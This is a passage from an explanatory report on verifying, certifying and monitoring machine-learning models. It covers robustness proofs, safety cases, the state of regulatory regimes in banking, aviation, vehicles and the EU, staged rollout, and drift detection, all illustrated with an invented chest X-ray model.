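In 2019, smoothing was the only certification method that worked on ImageNet's full-sized photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of the photographs for changes up to a distance of 0.5, and on 12% for changes up to a distance of 3. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of smoothing's sampling with a calculation and makes certification nearly ten times faster.

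*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1% rate of false guarantees is too high for security-critical uses, and instead uses a method that involves no sampling. The method limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input. If a score can move by at most 1 for each unit of change in the input, and it is 0.3 above the threshold, no input change smaller than 0.3 can remove the flag. The paper applies this method to models with billions of parameters, far larger than those in the competition.

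### What a proof is worth

Proofs are most useful against failures too rare for testing to find. Even if all 1.5 million simulated aircraft encounters had gone well, statistical testing could not have ruled out a failure rate of about two in a million. A proof rules out every violation of the proven property within the set of inputs it covers, including violations an attacker might find by searching for inputs that random sampling misses.

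Proving properties works well when the inputs are physical measurements and engineers can write down how the network should behave. For the competition, the aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. The properties include rules like "if these readings lie in this range, the estimate must lie in that one". Seven tools solved all 62 cases.

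The X-ray model takes pixels as input, and nobody can write a formula that picks out every image of a collapsed lung. A verifier therefore can't prove that the model finds all collapsed lungs, or even 90% of them. But it can prove, for one labelled image, that the model will still flag the collapsed lung after small changes to the pixels.

The validator could add such proofs to an ordinary test. Suppose the model flags 98 of 100 cases sampled from a hospital, and the verifier proves for 96 of them that no change of up to one brightness step per pixel would remove the flag. Counting the other four as failures, the validator can say with 95% confidence that the model misses, or could be made to miss by such a change, at most 8.9% of that hospital's cases. This conclusion still depends on how well the sample represents the hospital's cases.

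Resistance to small changes is also a narrow property. A new X-ray machine may alter every pixel by far more than one step. A model that has learned to flag chest tubes could pass all of these proofs, because a tube remains visible after a tiny change in brightness. One set of competition cases tests whether a network still recognises indoor objects when the camera moves, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

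Some researchers avoid this problem by using a second network to define the inputs. In one benchmark, a generator draws pictures of a vehicle ahead, given its distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the network that estimates the distance as one large network with five inputs, and checks that the estimate is close to the requested distance. The winning verifier solved 20 of the 21 cases, proving the property in only 8 and finding counterexamples in the other 12. A similar generator of chest X-rays could vary the size and position of the pocket of air. A proof would then cover every image the generator can draw, but somebody would still have to show that real patients' X-rays look like those images.

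Zheng and colleagues add that a proof about a model is useful in practice only when engineers connect it to what the whole system must do. For example, a proof about the pixels does not help if the flag appears beside the wrong patient's name.

### AI-written proofs of ordinary code

Proving properties of ordinary programs has long been possible, but few teams could afford the expert labour. AI systems now write both the code and the proof, and a conventional program checks the result, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning. Emergence AI's *VCG*, for example, turns an English description into a Python program. For each component it verifies, it supplies a certificate in Dafny, a language whose checker confirms that code meets a written specification. The company reports that VCG solved 94.4% of a standard set of short programming tasks at the first attempt, compared with 77% for the closest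 earlier system. The two systems used different language models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of VCG's method. The score also counts programs that passed tests, which is a weaker standard than proof.

Such tools could help with much of the software around the X-ray model. An AI could write the gate that compares miss rates with the limit and prove that the gate never passes a model that exceeds the limit at any hospital. It could do the same for the code that reverses inverted images, or for a simple fallback controller in a vehicle. The specification still has to be right. If the gate's specification does not count software crashes as misses, the checker will accept a gate that ignores them.

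The problem of the learned part remains, because there is still no specification of a collapsed lung for the AI to prove anything against. The proof tools used for ordinary code also work poorly on neural networks. Slides from a talk at the Topos Institute (2025) call such proofs infeasible, because networks are massive and have no parts with a meaning of their own. A person can prove a program correct one function at a time, but a network's layers don't provide such units.

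AI has also written a verifier for learned models. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to build vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 of the 3,373 main-track cases with no penalties for wrong answers. People had supplied the properties it checked.

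## Building a safety case and obtaining certification

A miss rate, a proof about pixels and a test of the flagging code each support a narrow claim about the X-ray model, but the safety board must decide whether the hospitals may use the model on patients. A safety case sets out the reasoning from those claims to that decision, so that anyone who doubts a step can find and challenge it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

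A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the model misses at most 10% of collapsed lungs at the third hospital". Evidence is a record that bears on the claim, such as a signed test result showing four misses in 100 cases. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here, a model that misses more than 10% of collapsed lungs would miss four or fewer in 100 cases at most 2.4% of the time, provided the 100 cases are typical of the patients the model is meant to find.

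Developers are tempted to leave out the argument because the link between the evidence and the claim looks obvious, but writing it down reveals the assumption that the test patients are typical. That assumption was false for the model that had learned to recognise chest tubes, which is why it passed its test.

A broad claim usually needs several narrower claims to support it. In the hypothetical hospital example, the top claim might be that the model is acceptably safe to use for flagging collapsed lungs in adults at the eight hospitals. The board could ask the developer and the hospitals to support it as follows.

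| Claim | Evidence | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model misses at most 10% of cases at each hospital | At most four misses in 100 cases at every hospital | The test cases are typical of untreated patients there |
| 2. It raises false alarms on at most 5% of the other images | Results on the same hospitals' X-rays | Radiologists still act on flags at that rate |
| 3. Software marks images outside the operating domain "not analysed" | Tests with children's X-rays, unapproved machines and inverted images | The testers thought of the kinds that matter |
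| 4. At most one image in a million puts a flag beside the wrong name | Three million replayed images without an error | The replay ran the same code as the live system |
| 5. A radiologist reads every image, flagged or not | Reading records from all eight hospitals | They read unflagged images as carefully as before |

Claim 5 is about people, and the other claims depend on it more than they appear to. If radiologists start to skim unflagged images, each case the model misses does more harm than it would have before they used the model.

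The five claims establish the top claim only if they are all true and together cover every serious way the model could cause harm. They leave out the harm to a patient with severe pneumonia whose X-ray moves down the list each time the model flags someone else's. Once a reviewer notices this gap, the board can add a sixth claim about waiting times.

A safety case can also persuade people of something untrue. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway. Someone outside the team should therefore check each claim in a safety case for ways it could be false.

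### What software can recheck

If the hospitals store the safety case as data, with each piece of evidence tied to the hash of the model it describes, a program can do much of the upkeep. It can repeat the release gate's checks and, when a piece of evidence fails, mark every claim that relied on it, up to the top-level claim.

Suppose the developer adds training images and produces a new version. The evidence for claims 1 and 2 refers to the old weights, so both claims lose their support, and so does the top claim. Claim 4 still holds because the code that attaches names to flags has not changed. Claim 3 is less clear. The check for unusual images runs separately from the model, but it compares each image with the training images, and those have changed. The program will detect that claim 3 may be affected only if someone recorded that the check depends on the training images.

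It would probably leave claim 5 alone, since a hospital's reading records contain no reference to the weights. But a new version with more false alarms could change how carefully radiologists read. In Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's replay of public software projects, 3.3% of changes relied on an out-of-date result, which shows how easily people leave out connections like these.

The assumptions in the right-hand column rest mostly on judgement, whether a person or an AI system drafted the argument. Software can compare the ages of the test patients with those in the hospital's records, but somebody has to decide that age matters and that treatment with a chest tube matters more. Software also cannot determine whether the list of harms is complete or whether missing one case in ten is acceptable.

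### Safety cases that update themselves

Zheng and colleagues would go further and update the argument with results from live operation. In their "continuous assurance case", each safety claim comes with its evidence and the assumptions that keep the evidence valid, and new results can strengthen, challenge or overturn the claim. For example, a shift in the inputs may invalidate the tests that engineers used to set an alarm threshold, even if the system is still safe. Zheng and colleagues would also keep proofs, statistics and field reports separate instead of merging them into one confidence score, because each depends on different assumptions.

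The research agenda proposes this but does not test it. Zheng and colleagues list the rules for revising claims as an open problem. The X-ray example shows why these rules are hard to write.

Each hospital produces 100 new cases every 20 days. Under the board's rule, four or fewer misses in those cases support claim 1, sixteen or more show with 95% confidence that it is false, and anything in between leaves it open. A good model that truly misses 5% of cases has only a 44% chance of missing four or fewer, so its claim would go unsupported in more than half of a hospital's reviews even if nothing had changed. Software that withdrew the model each time would repeatedly take its flags away from radiologists for no reason.

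Pooling the last 200 cases makes the claim more stable, since the same model then passes 80% of the time. But old results can hide a new fault. If the model misses three of the first 100 cases and nine of the next 100, it still passes with 12 misses in 200, even though the recent misses may be the start of a decline. The board has to choose how much history to count. Counting more reduces false alarms about the model but delays the detection of real problems.

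Zheng and colleagues also hope that replacing one component will require new evidence only for the claims it affects, instead of a complete recertification. That could save a lot of work when the code around a model changes, but less when the model is retrained, because retraining can change any output and so affects every claim about the model's performance.

### Certifying a product, a process or an organisation

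A certificate is meant for those who can't read the safety case and be persuaded by it, such as a hospital buying a model from a company it has never dealt with. Anisetti and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which an authority defines the property to certify, what must have that property, and the evidence required. An accredited laboratory then collects the evidence.

A product certificate shows that one specific product, such as a particular version of the X-ray model, met a stated requirement based on stated evidence. It does not cover the next version, or use in a hospital with different machines.

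Process certification assesses how a team works. An assessor checks that the developer set quality requirements for the data, kept the test images separate, recorded each training run and investigated errors. These practices make some faults less likely, but they are weak evidence about any one model. A team could follow every step and still produce the version that missed 16 of 100 cases at the eighth hospital.

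ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage AI, and auditors certify companies against it. The certificate shows that a company has assigned responsibilities and reviews its risks, but it does not depend on how well the company's model performs at any particular hospital.

A product test is still not sufficient by itself, because a bad model can pass by luck or by relying on chest tubes. A process assessor would ask for records of who was in the training data, and those records give a reviewer a chance to spot the tubes.

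Anisetti and colleagues would allow either separate certificates for a model's data, training and behaviour or a single merged one. With separate certificates, their malware detector would have earned one for "robust" training data while catching none of the disguised malware. A buyer who saw only the word "robust" could easily misread it. They therefore argue that the definition of a property must specify how to test it, including how to construct the attacks.

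### Where the rules stand

Regulators use these kinds of evidence in very different proportions. In early December 2026 the main regimes stood as follows.

| Regime | What it covers | Who judges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance SR 26-2 | How banks manage statistical models and most older kinds of AI | The bank, under supervision | In effect, not enforceable |
| OCC examiner framework | Banks' use of generative AI and AI agents | Bank examiners | In effect, sets no requirements |
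| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Developing learned models for aviation | Aviation regulators | Draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | The manufacturer and its assessors | Published, voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles | The manufacturer and an independent assessor | Published, voluntary |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | The provider or an outside body | Law, with high-risk duties starting in 2027 and 2028 |

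### US banks

US bank regulators do not certify models but publish guidance on managing them. From 2011 this guidance was SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which they expect to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

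The guidance calls for more effort when more is at stake. A bank judges how material a model is by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. A model that helps to meet a legal requirement generally calls for more scrutiny. Validators then examine the model's design, compare its outputs with actual outcomes and monitor it in use. If the theory behind a model is hard to assess, as it is for a neural network, they can use methods for interpreting its outputs or compare it with other models.

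Under SR 26-2, banks normally validate a model before they first use it, but an urgent business need can justify using it earlier, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. This is an important difference from the invented X-ray gate, which blocks any model whose evidence is missing. Under the guidance, the rigour of a review also matters more than where the reviewers sit in the organisation, though they should still be independent enough to stay objective.

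A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which acts on its own, on the grounds that both are new and changing rapidly. The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applicants but not a language model that summarises their letters. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

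In November the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its own examiners, announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows an executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what US law had called artificial intelligence. The framework has sixteen components, including permitted use, human oversight, testing and recovery from failures. Its main principle is that controls should grow with the consequences of a failure, not with the sophistication of the technology. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

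Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out what examiners may look for. Before deployment, a bank might write down what an agent may do, which data and systems it may reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. A person might approve each action with serious consequences in advance, and monitor other actions and step in when necessary. The bank might also adjust how often it validates a model that its supplier updates continuously.

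The framework creates no requirements for banks, so the words "may" and "might" are accurate here. It has no equivalent of the 10% limit. An examiner can ask whether a bank tested its agent, but the examiner and the bank have to work out how good the results should be. The OCC expects to revise the document regularly. AI helped prepare it, and a person reviewed and approved the text.

### Aviation

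Aviation regulators have long relied on common standards to approve products. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing a standard for machine-learning models. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

The ARP6983 / ED-324 document is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the US regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026 after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and other supporting material are due in mid-2027.

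The first edition of the standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before installation and then stay fixed. Companies could use it only for functions at level C or below on aviation's criticality scale, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace manufacturers, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

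The draft treats the model and the code that prepares its data as a single unit. Developers write requirements for that unit, set quality criteria for the data, and split the data into training, validation and test sets. They train the model and verify it against the requirements. They then transfer it to the aircraft's computer, which may be far less powerful than the one used for training, and show that it performs as it did before. From there, the existing software and hardware standards apply.

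EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has published guidance along similar lines. It wants developers to quantify how well a model will perform on unseen inputs, explain its outputs in terms that engineers and pilots can each use, and record data that would help accident investigators. EASA will not at first accept learned components at levels A and B, and developers cannot claim a lower level because the model is only a small part of a larger system. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements.

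The FAA has started from individual projects instead. In one, Collins Aerospace replaced a heavy calculation with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operating domain, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could show compliance. This is a useful precedent for low-risk advice, but it offers little guidance on functions that act without a pilot's decision. Cofer, one of the three people who report the project, works for Collins.

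Bezzecchi and colleagues also report an FAA objection based on the difference between certifying a process and certifying a product. The agency worries that the draft standard puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on the model they install. It would prefer that developers set requirements for measurable characteristics of the finished model and prove that the installed system meets them. Several of these characteristics have counterparts in the X-ray example.

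| Characteristic the FAA looks for | Counterpart for the invented X-ray model |
|---|---|
| Expected error | The miss rate at each hospital |
| Level of confidence | The 95% upper limit on that rate |
| Sensitivity | How many flags change when images get 5% brighter |
| Behaviour outside the operating domain | What happens to a child's X-ray |
| Completeness of the data | Whether every hospital and make of machine appears |

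If the two regulators do not agree, a manufacturer may have to do the certification work twice. EASA is mainly concerned about the draft's timing, because it has to write its own rules under the EU AI Act and wants the standard ready to support them.

### Road vehicles

Car makers already had two relevant standards. ISO 26262 covers harm caused by faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers harm caused by an inadequate design, even when the system works as designed, such as a camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian at dusk. Most errors by learned models are of the second kind, since nothing in the car has broken.

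ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components. Manufacturers who follow it derive safety requirements for each component from the needs of the whole vehicle, set requirements for the data, argue from the test results that the component is safe enough, and keep checking it after sale. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full international standard and must later convert into one or withdraw.

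UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision, is built around the safety case. The manufacturer writes the case, and an independent assessor checks that it addresses a long list of hazards and known mistakes. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims, so that a bad reading in service shows which part of the argument has failed. Zheng and colleagues want to automate something close to this.

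UL 4600 sets no pass mark, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles. It can therefore cover delivery robots as well as lorries, but the manufacturer must propose what counts as safe enough, and the assessor must judge whether the reasons are good. The aviation committee drew on UL 4600 for its draft standard, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, but that draft puts more weight on prescribed development steps.

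### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, meaning those whose purpose could affect people's safety or rights. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) summarises what a provider must have in place: risk management, control of the data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements. The provider can then apply the CE mark to declare that the system complies. After the sale, the provider must keep collecting information about the system's performance.

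Who carries out the assessment depends on the system. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, the provider does the assessment itself. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body and authorised by a member state, unless the provider has fully applied recognised European standards. If a product already needs outside approval under other EU laws, the notified body that handles that approval also checks the AI requirements.

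The last route would apply to the X-ray model, because EU law treats diagnostic software of this kind as a medical device that a notified body must examine. A company selling a tool to rank job applicants could itself declare that the tool meets the same requirements, without an outside examination.

The duties for high-risk systems have not started. The original Act would have applied them to the listed uses from August 2026 and to products from August 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the EU Council gave final approval to an amendment in June. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Until then, the X-ray model needs approval only under the law on medical devices.

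The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify a number. The 10% limit would still have to come from the hospitals' safety board or from the developer's own claims, and the notified body would check the evidence for it.

### Certificates for models that change

A product certificate describes one version of a product as it was when tested. Zheng and colleagues consider such certificates a poor match for systems that developers update and whose inputs drift. Anisetti and colleagues likewise want certification to continue throughout a model's life, and even to guide how developers change it.

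In the invented example, collecting 100 cases from each hospital takes 20 days. If the developer retrained the model every week, there would be two newer versions before the validator had collected enough cases to test the first. Freezing the model would avoid this problem but would not prevent drift. The certificate would stay valid even if the model began to miss a fifth of the cases at one hospital.

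Certifying a fixed version of a model lets people establish who is responsible for what. Suppose a model fails to flag a patient's collapsed lung in March and the family complains in June. If the hospital ran only one certified version, an investigator can load it, run the same X-ray through it and compare the result with the evidence the certifying board saw. If the model changed every week and nobody kept the old versions, the investigator cannot tell whether the fault was present when the board approved the model or an update introduced it. The FAA plans to limit its first approvals to models that do not change once installed.

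Ferrario and Hatherley add that even updates that break no rules can mislead users. They use the term "update opacity" for cases where an expert cannot tell why the new version gives a different answer from the old one on the same input. Doctors learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can invalidate what they have learned.

Suppose the X-ray model finds 38 of the day's 40 collapsed lungs both before and after an update, but false alarms rise from 2% of the other images to 4.9%. Both versions meet the 5% limit, and the update would pass every gate. But false flags would rise from about 39 a day to about 96, and the share of all flags that are right would fall from roughly half to 28%. A radiologist who had learned to expect half of the flags to be right would now be badly mistaken.

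Ferrario and Hatherley don't conclude that updates should stop, but suggest telling each group of users about a change only when it passes a threshold that matters for their work. For radiologists, an obvious measure would be the share of flags that are correct. Announcing every change would not work, because a doctor in an emergency department has no time to read release notes. The proposal is conceptual, and someone would still have to find out which thresholds help doctors and which they learn to ignore.

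Accountability requires the hospital to know which version of a model produced each output, to keep that version, and to have evidence about it, but it does not strictly require that the model never change. Software can easily handle the first two requirements by storing a hash with every result and archiving the weights. The need for evidence limits how often the model can change. Regulators can reduce the paperwork by approving some kinds of change in advance, but with five cases a day at each hospital, the developer cannot release a new version every week and also test each one on 100 fresh cases from every hospital.

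## Releasing in stages and monitoring in use

Even if a model is tested and certified before it goes into use, it is uncertain how staff will act on its outputs and how well it will perform on live data. Hospitals can limit the harm from surprises by introducing the model in stages and making sure they can withdraw it.

### From shadow running to rollback

In the invented hospital example, the first stage is shadow running, which tests the model together with the live data feed while hiding its flags from radiologists. This would reveal that the eighth hospital's images arrive inverted. It cannot show whether radiologists act on the flags or start to skim unflagged images. The direct risk to patients is small, but the hospitals must decide beforehand what to do when the hidden output shows a collapsed lung that a radiologist missed.

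Shadow running gets harder once staff rely on a model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Ideally, both versions would have run silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts, so the new version went live and the old one ran in the background.

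In a limited release, radiologists at one or two hospitals see the flags. The hospitals can now observe how the flags affect work and how long other patients wait. A fault can also now harm patients, though at one hospital it affects five cases a day instead of 40. Choosing the hospitals at random makes the comparison with the others fairer, because otherwise the best-staffed hospitals might volunteer first. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, suggest randomised trials of this kind, but warn that they are costly and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. With only eight hospitals, the two groups could also differ a lot by chance.

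Full release increases the number of images the software processes, so rare faults show up sooner. Suppose the software puts a flag beside the wrong patient's name once in a million images. A hospital that reads 250 images a day would wait about 11 years, on average, for the first such error. All eight hospitals together would wait about 500 days, but by then every hospital is exposed to the fault.

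Rollback means returning to the previous version, or to working without a model. If misses then fall, the new version probably caused the problem. The hospitals need to keep the old weights with the matching settings and image-preparation code, and to practise the switch beforehand. Otherwise the rollback may introduce a new fault.

### Drift in the inputs and in the right answers

Few medical AI products seem to come with a plan for detecting when their performance declines. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study that found such a plan for only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

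*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, distinguishes data drift from concept drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as a new X-ray machine might cause. Concept drift is a change in how the right answers depend on the inputs. For example, if radiologists adopted a guideline that counted smaller pockets of air as a collapsed lung, the images would look the same, but the right answer for some of them would change, and a model that had learned the old rule would miss those cases.

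Only data drift is visible without labels. A monitor that has no labels can use only the images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the model's outputs $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$, so whatever it calculates has the form

$$M = g\big(x_1, \dots, x_n,\; f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)\big)$$

This formula does not use the correct answers, so $M$ stays the same if only they change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) checked this on loan data by altering only the records of who had defaulted, and none of its label-free measures changed.

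Some data drift is easy to notice. At its permitted limits, the X-ray model raises about 134 flags a day, so a jump to 250 would be obvious. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used sepsis model began to raise more alerts, which probably disrupted care, according to *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. Detecting subtler changes requires a statistical test.

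### A drift test step by step

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested drift alarms on chest X-rays. Their main test works as follows.

1. Take 200 reference images from a period when the model worked well, and 200 recent ones.
2. Run each image through the network and record the 1,024 numbers it computes just before its final layer. Compress these to 64.
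3. Transform the 64 numbers so that their averages also reflect the spread and shape of the data. Then measure the distance between the averages of the two groups.
4. Mix all 400 images, divide them at random into two groups of 200, and measure the distance again. Do this 999 times.
5. Count the shuffles, $b$, that gave a distance at least as large as the real one, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+999}$$

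If nothing has changed, the real division is equivalent to a random one, so its distance should not be unusually large. If only 20 of the 999 shuffles produce a distance at least as large, $p$ is 0.021. This is below a threshold of 0.05, so the software raises an alarm.

### How well alarms predict worse performance

Badea and colleagues altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation, and tried each on two networks. The test raised an alarm in 97% of these trials. A similar test that compared only the networks' outputs did so in 52%.

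They then changed the 1,024 internal numbers in directions that don't affect the final layer's output. The outputs stayed the same to more than 12 decimal places, so the change could not have harmed performance. The main test still raised an alarm all six times, while the test on the outputs never did. An alarm can therefore reflect a real change that has no effect on how well the model works.

The average change in the predicted probabilities was a better guide to harm. It predicted the rise in one error measure about twice as accurately as a guess based on the average harm from other alterations. But it predicted the harm to the networks' ranking of patients less accurately than that guess did. Both networks were mediocre at the task, and neither result concerned collapsed lungs, though the gap between detecting change and detecting harm also appeared in two better networks.

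Real hospital data show the same gap. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their test detected the change, with some delay, but the model's overall accuracy remained stable. Accuracy can even improve after a shift, as it did by 9.5 percentage points on one dataset in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026).

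Monitors can also fail to warn of harm. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation of drift in which the share of a model's positive predictions that were right fell from 78% to below 70%, while none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. Some went off occasionally, but they had also done so before the drift.

Newer methods are designed to detect only harmful change. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) bases the alarm on disagreement between models and reports few false alarms for harmless shifts. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) estimates performance from the model's confidence, after correcting it separately for each class. If ten flags each have a corrected confidence of 0.9, about nine should be right. The formula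 above still limits both methods, so both would give wrong results if the definition of a collapsed lung changed.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports a more favourable result from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Label-free monitoring detected significant shifts, and updating the model when drift appeared improved its performance during the pandemic. A drift alarm can therefore reasonably prompt people to label recent cases and measure performance, as Kore and colleagues suggest, but it is weak grounds for withdrawing a model.

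### False alarms

Suppose the hospitals run six drift checks a day at each hospital and two for the whole group, making 50. Each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Over a year, they can expect

$$50 \times 0.01 \times 365 \approx 183$$

false alarms, or one every two days. Staff who investigate a few dozen of these and find nothing may stop looking. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies, list such "alert fatigue" among the main difficulties practitioners report.

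The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of checks. With a threshold of 0.02% per check, the hospitals would get about four false alarms a year, but they would detect real drift later. If a check's results follow the normal curve and it would catch a certain drift on 75% of days at the old threshold, it would catch that drift on only 29% of days at the new one. The average wait for an alarm would rise from 1.3 days to 3.4. The shuffling test would also need at least 4,999 shuffles, because with 999 it cannot produce a $p$ below 0.001.

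*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested five common detectors and found that the correction greatly reduced false alarms but made some detectors less sensitive. One detector raised alarms almost constantly when it had fewer than about 200 samples. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to tune detectors until they gave no false alarms on unchanging data. Two still gave false alarms at every setting, and a third stopped only at a threshold that made it miss every drift in one standard test.

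These calculations also assume that successive images are unrelated, but Monday's X-rays may differ from Sunday's every week. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), detectors tuned on shuffled data gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on real data in its original order. Tuning them on the unshuffled data removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all the faults the researchers had planted.

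With small samples, a test can miss a real change in the patient mix. When Kore and colleagues simulated a rise in the share of male patients, their test never reached significance with 500 images. With 4,000 images, it reached significance once the increase was 40%. One of the invented hospitals would take 16 days to collect that many.

### Waiting for labels

Measuring the miss rate directly avoids the weaknesses of drift alarms, but it takes time. At five cases a day, one hospital needs about ten days to collect 49 labelled collapsed lungs, the number needed to pass the strict test if the model misses none.

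Suppose the model's miss rate at that hospital doubles from the permitted 10% to 20%. The software needs at least ten misses in the 49 cases to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 10%. So after ten days and about ten missed patients, the hospital has only a 53% chance of having detected the increase. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as a true detection only if it comes within a set time after the drift begins. For the X-ray model, the safety board would have to set that time by deciding how many extra missed patients it could tolerate.

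The ten days also rest on the assumption that labels arrive immediately. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a simulated monitor with immediate labels raised an alarm soon after performance began to fall. When labels were delayed by months to years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes, the monitor raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

X-ray labels can come sooner, because radiologists write a report on each image. Nirujan and colleagues describe a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from these reports and compares them with the imaging model's answers. People then review the disagreements. Labelling this way takes little human work, but the language model can misread a report, and the report itself can be wrong.

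### How a model distorts its own monitoring

Radiologists may have seen the model's flags before writing the reports that the monitoring uses. Suppose the model misses eight of a day's 40 collapsed lungs, or 20%. Radiologists, reassured by the absence of flags, overlook five of those eight. Their reports then list 35 cases, of which the model missed three. The measured miss rate is 8.6%, which is within the limit, and the figures omit the five patients missed by both the model and the radiologists.

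Models that predict a future event have a different problem, because successful treatment removes the evidence that the prediction was right. Suppose the hospitals also checked whether the X-ray model had flagged the patients who later became critically ill. Without early treatment, ten of the 40 would become critically ill, and the model flags nine of them. Doctors treat those nine early, which prevents six from becoming critically ill. The records now show four critically ill patients, one of them unflagged, so the model seems to miss 25% of cases. If the doctors had ignored the flags, the figure would have been 10%.

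The distortion can be large. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose real performance stayed constant. When its alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed share of cases it detected was off by about 40% of its true value, and the observed share of alerts that were right was off by about 65%.

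They propose adding the prevented cases back:

$$\text{share detected} = 1 - \frac{\text{ill patients without a flag}}{\text{ill patients recorded} + \text{illnesses prevented}}$$

In the invented example, this gives $1 - 1/(4+6)$, or 90%, which is correct. But the hospitals have to estimate the number of prevented illnesses from how well the treatment works, because they cannot count them. No test can rule out that an unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients has biased the estimate.

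Another solution is to withhold the model's output from randomly chosen patients and measure its performance on them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that to retrain a model safely, developers need up-to-date data on patients treated without it. Ansari and colleagues object that once a model is part of normal care, withholding it from some patients may put them at risk.

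A harmful model can look accurate for the same reason. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies an artificial lung to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with a predicted chance of 9% does not get the machine and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts 0% for similar patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can harm patients in this way and still rank them well by risk, and that worse ranking after release is sometimes a sign that the model is helping. A program that automatically withdrew any model whose measured accuracy fell could therefore remove a good model and keep a harmful one.

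### The Epic sepsis model

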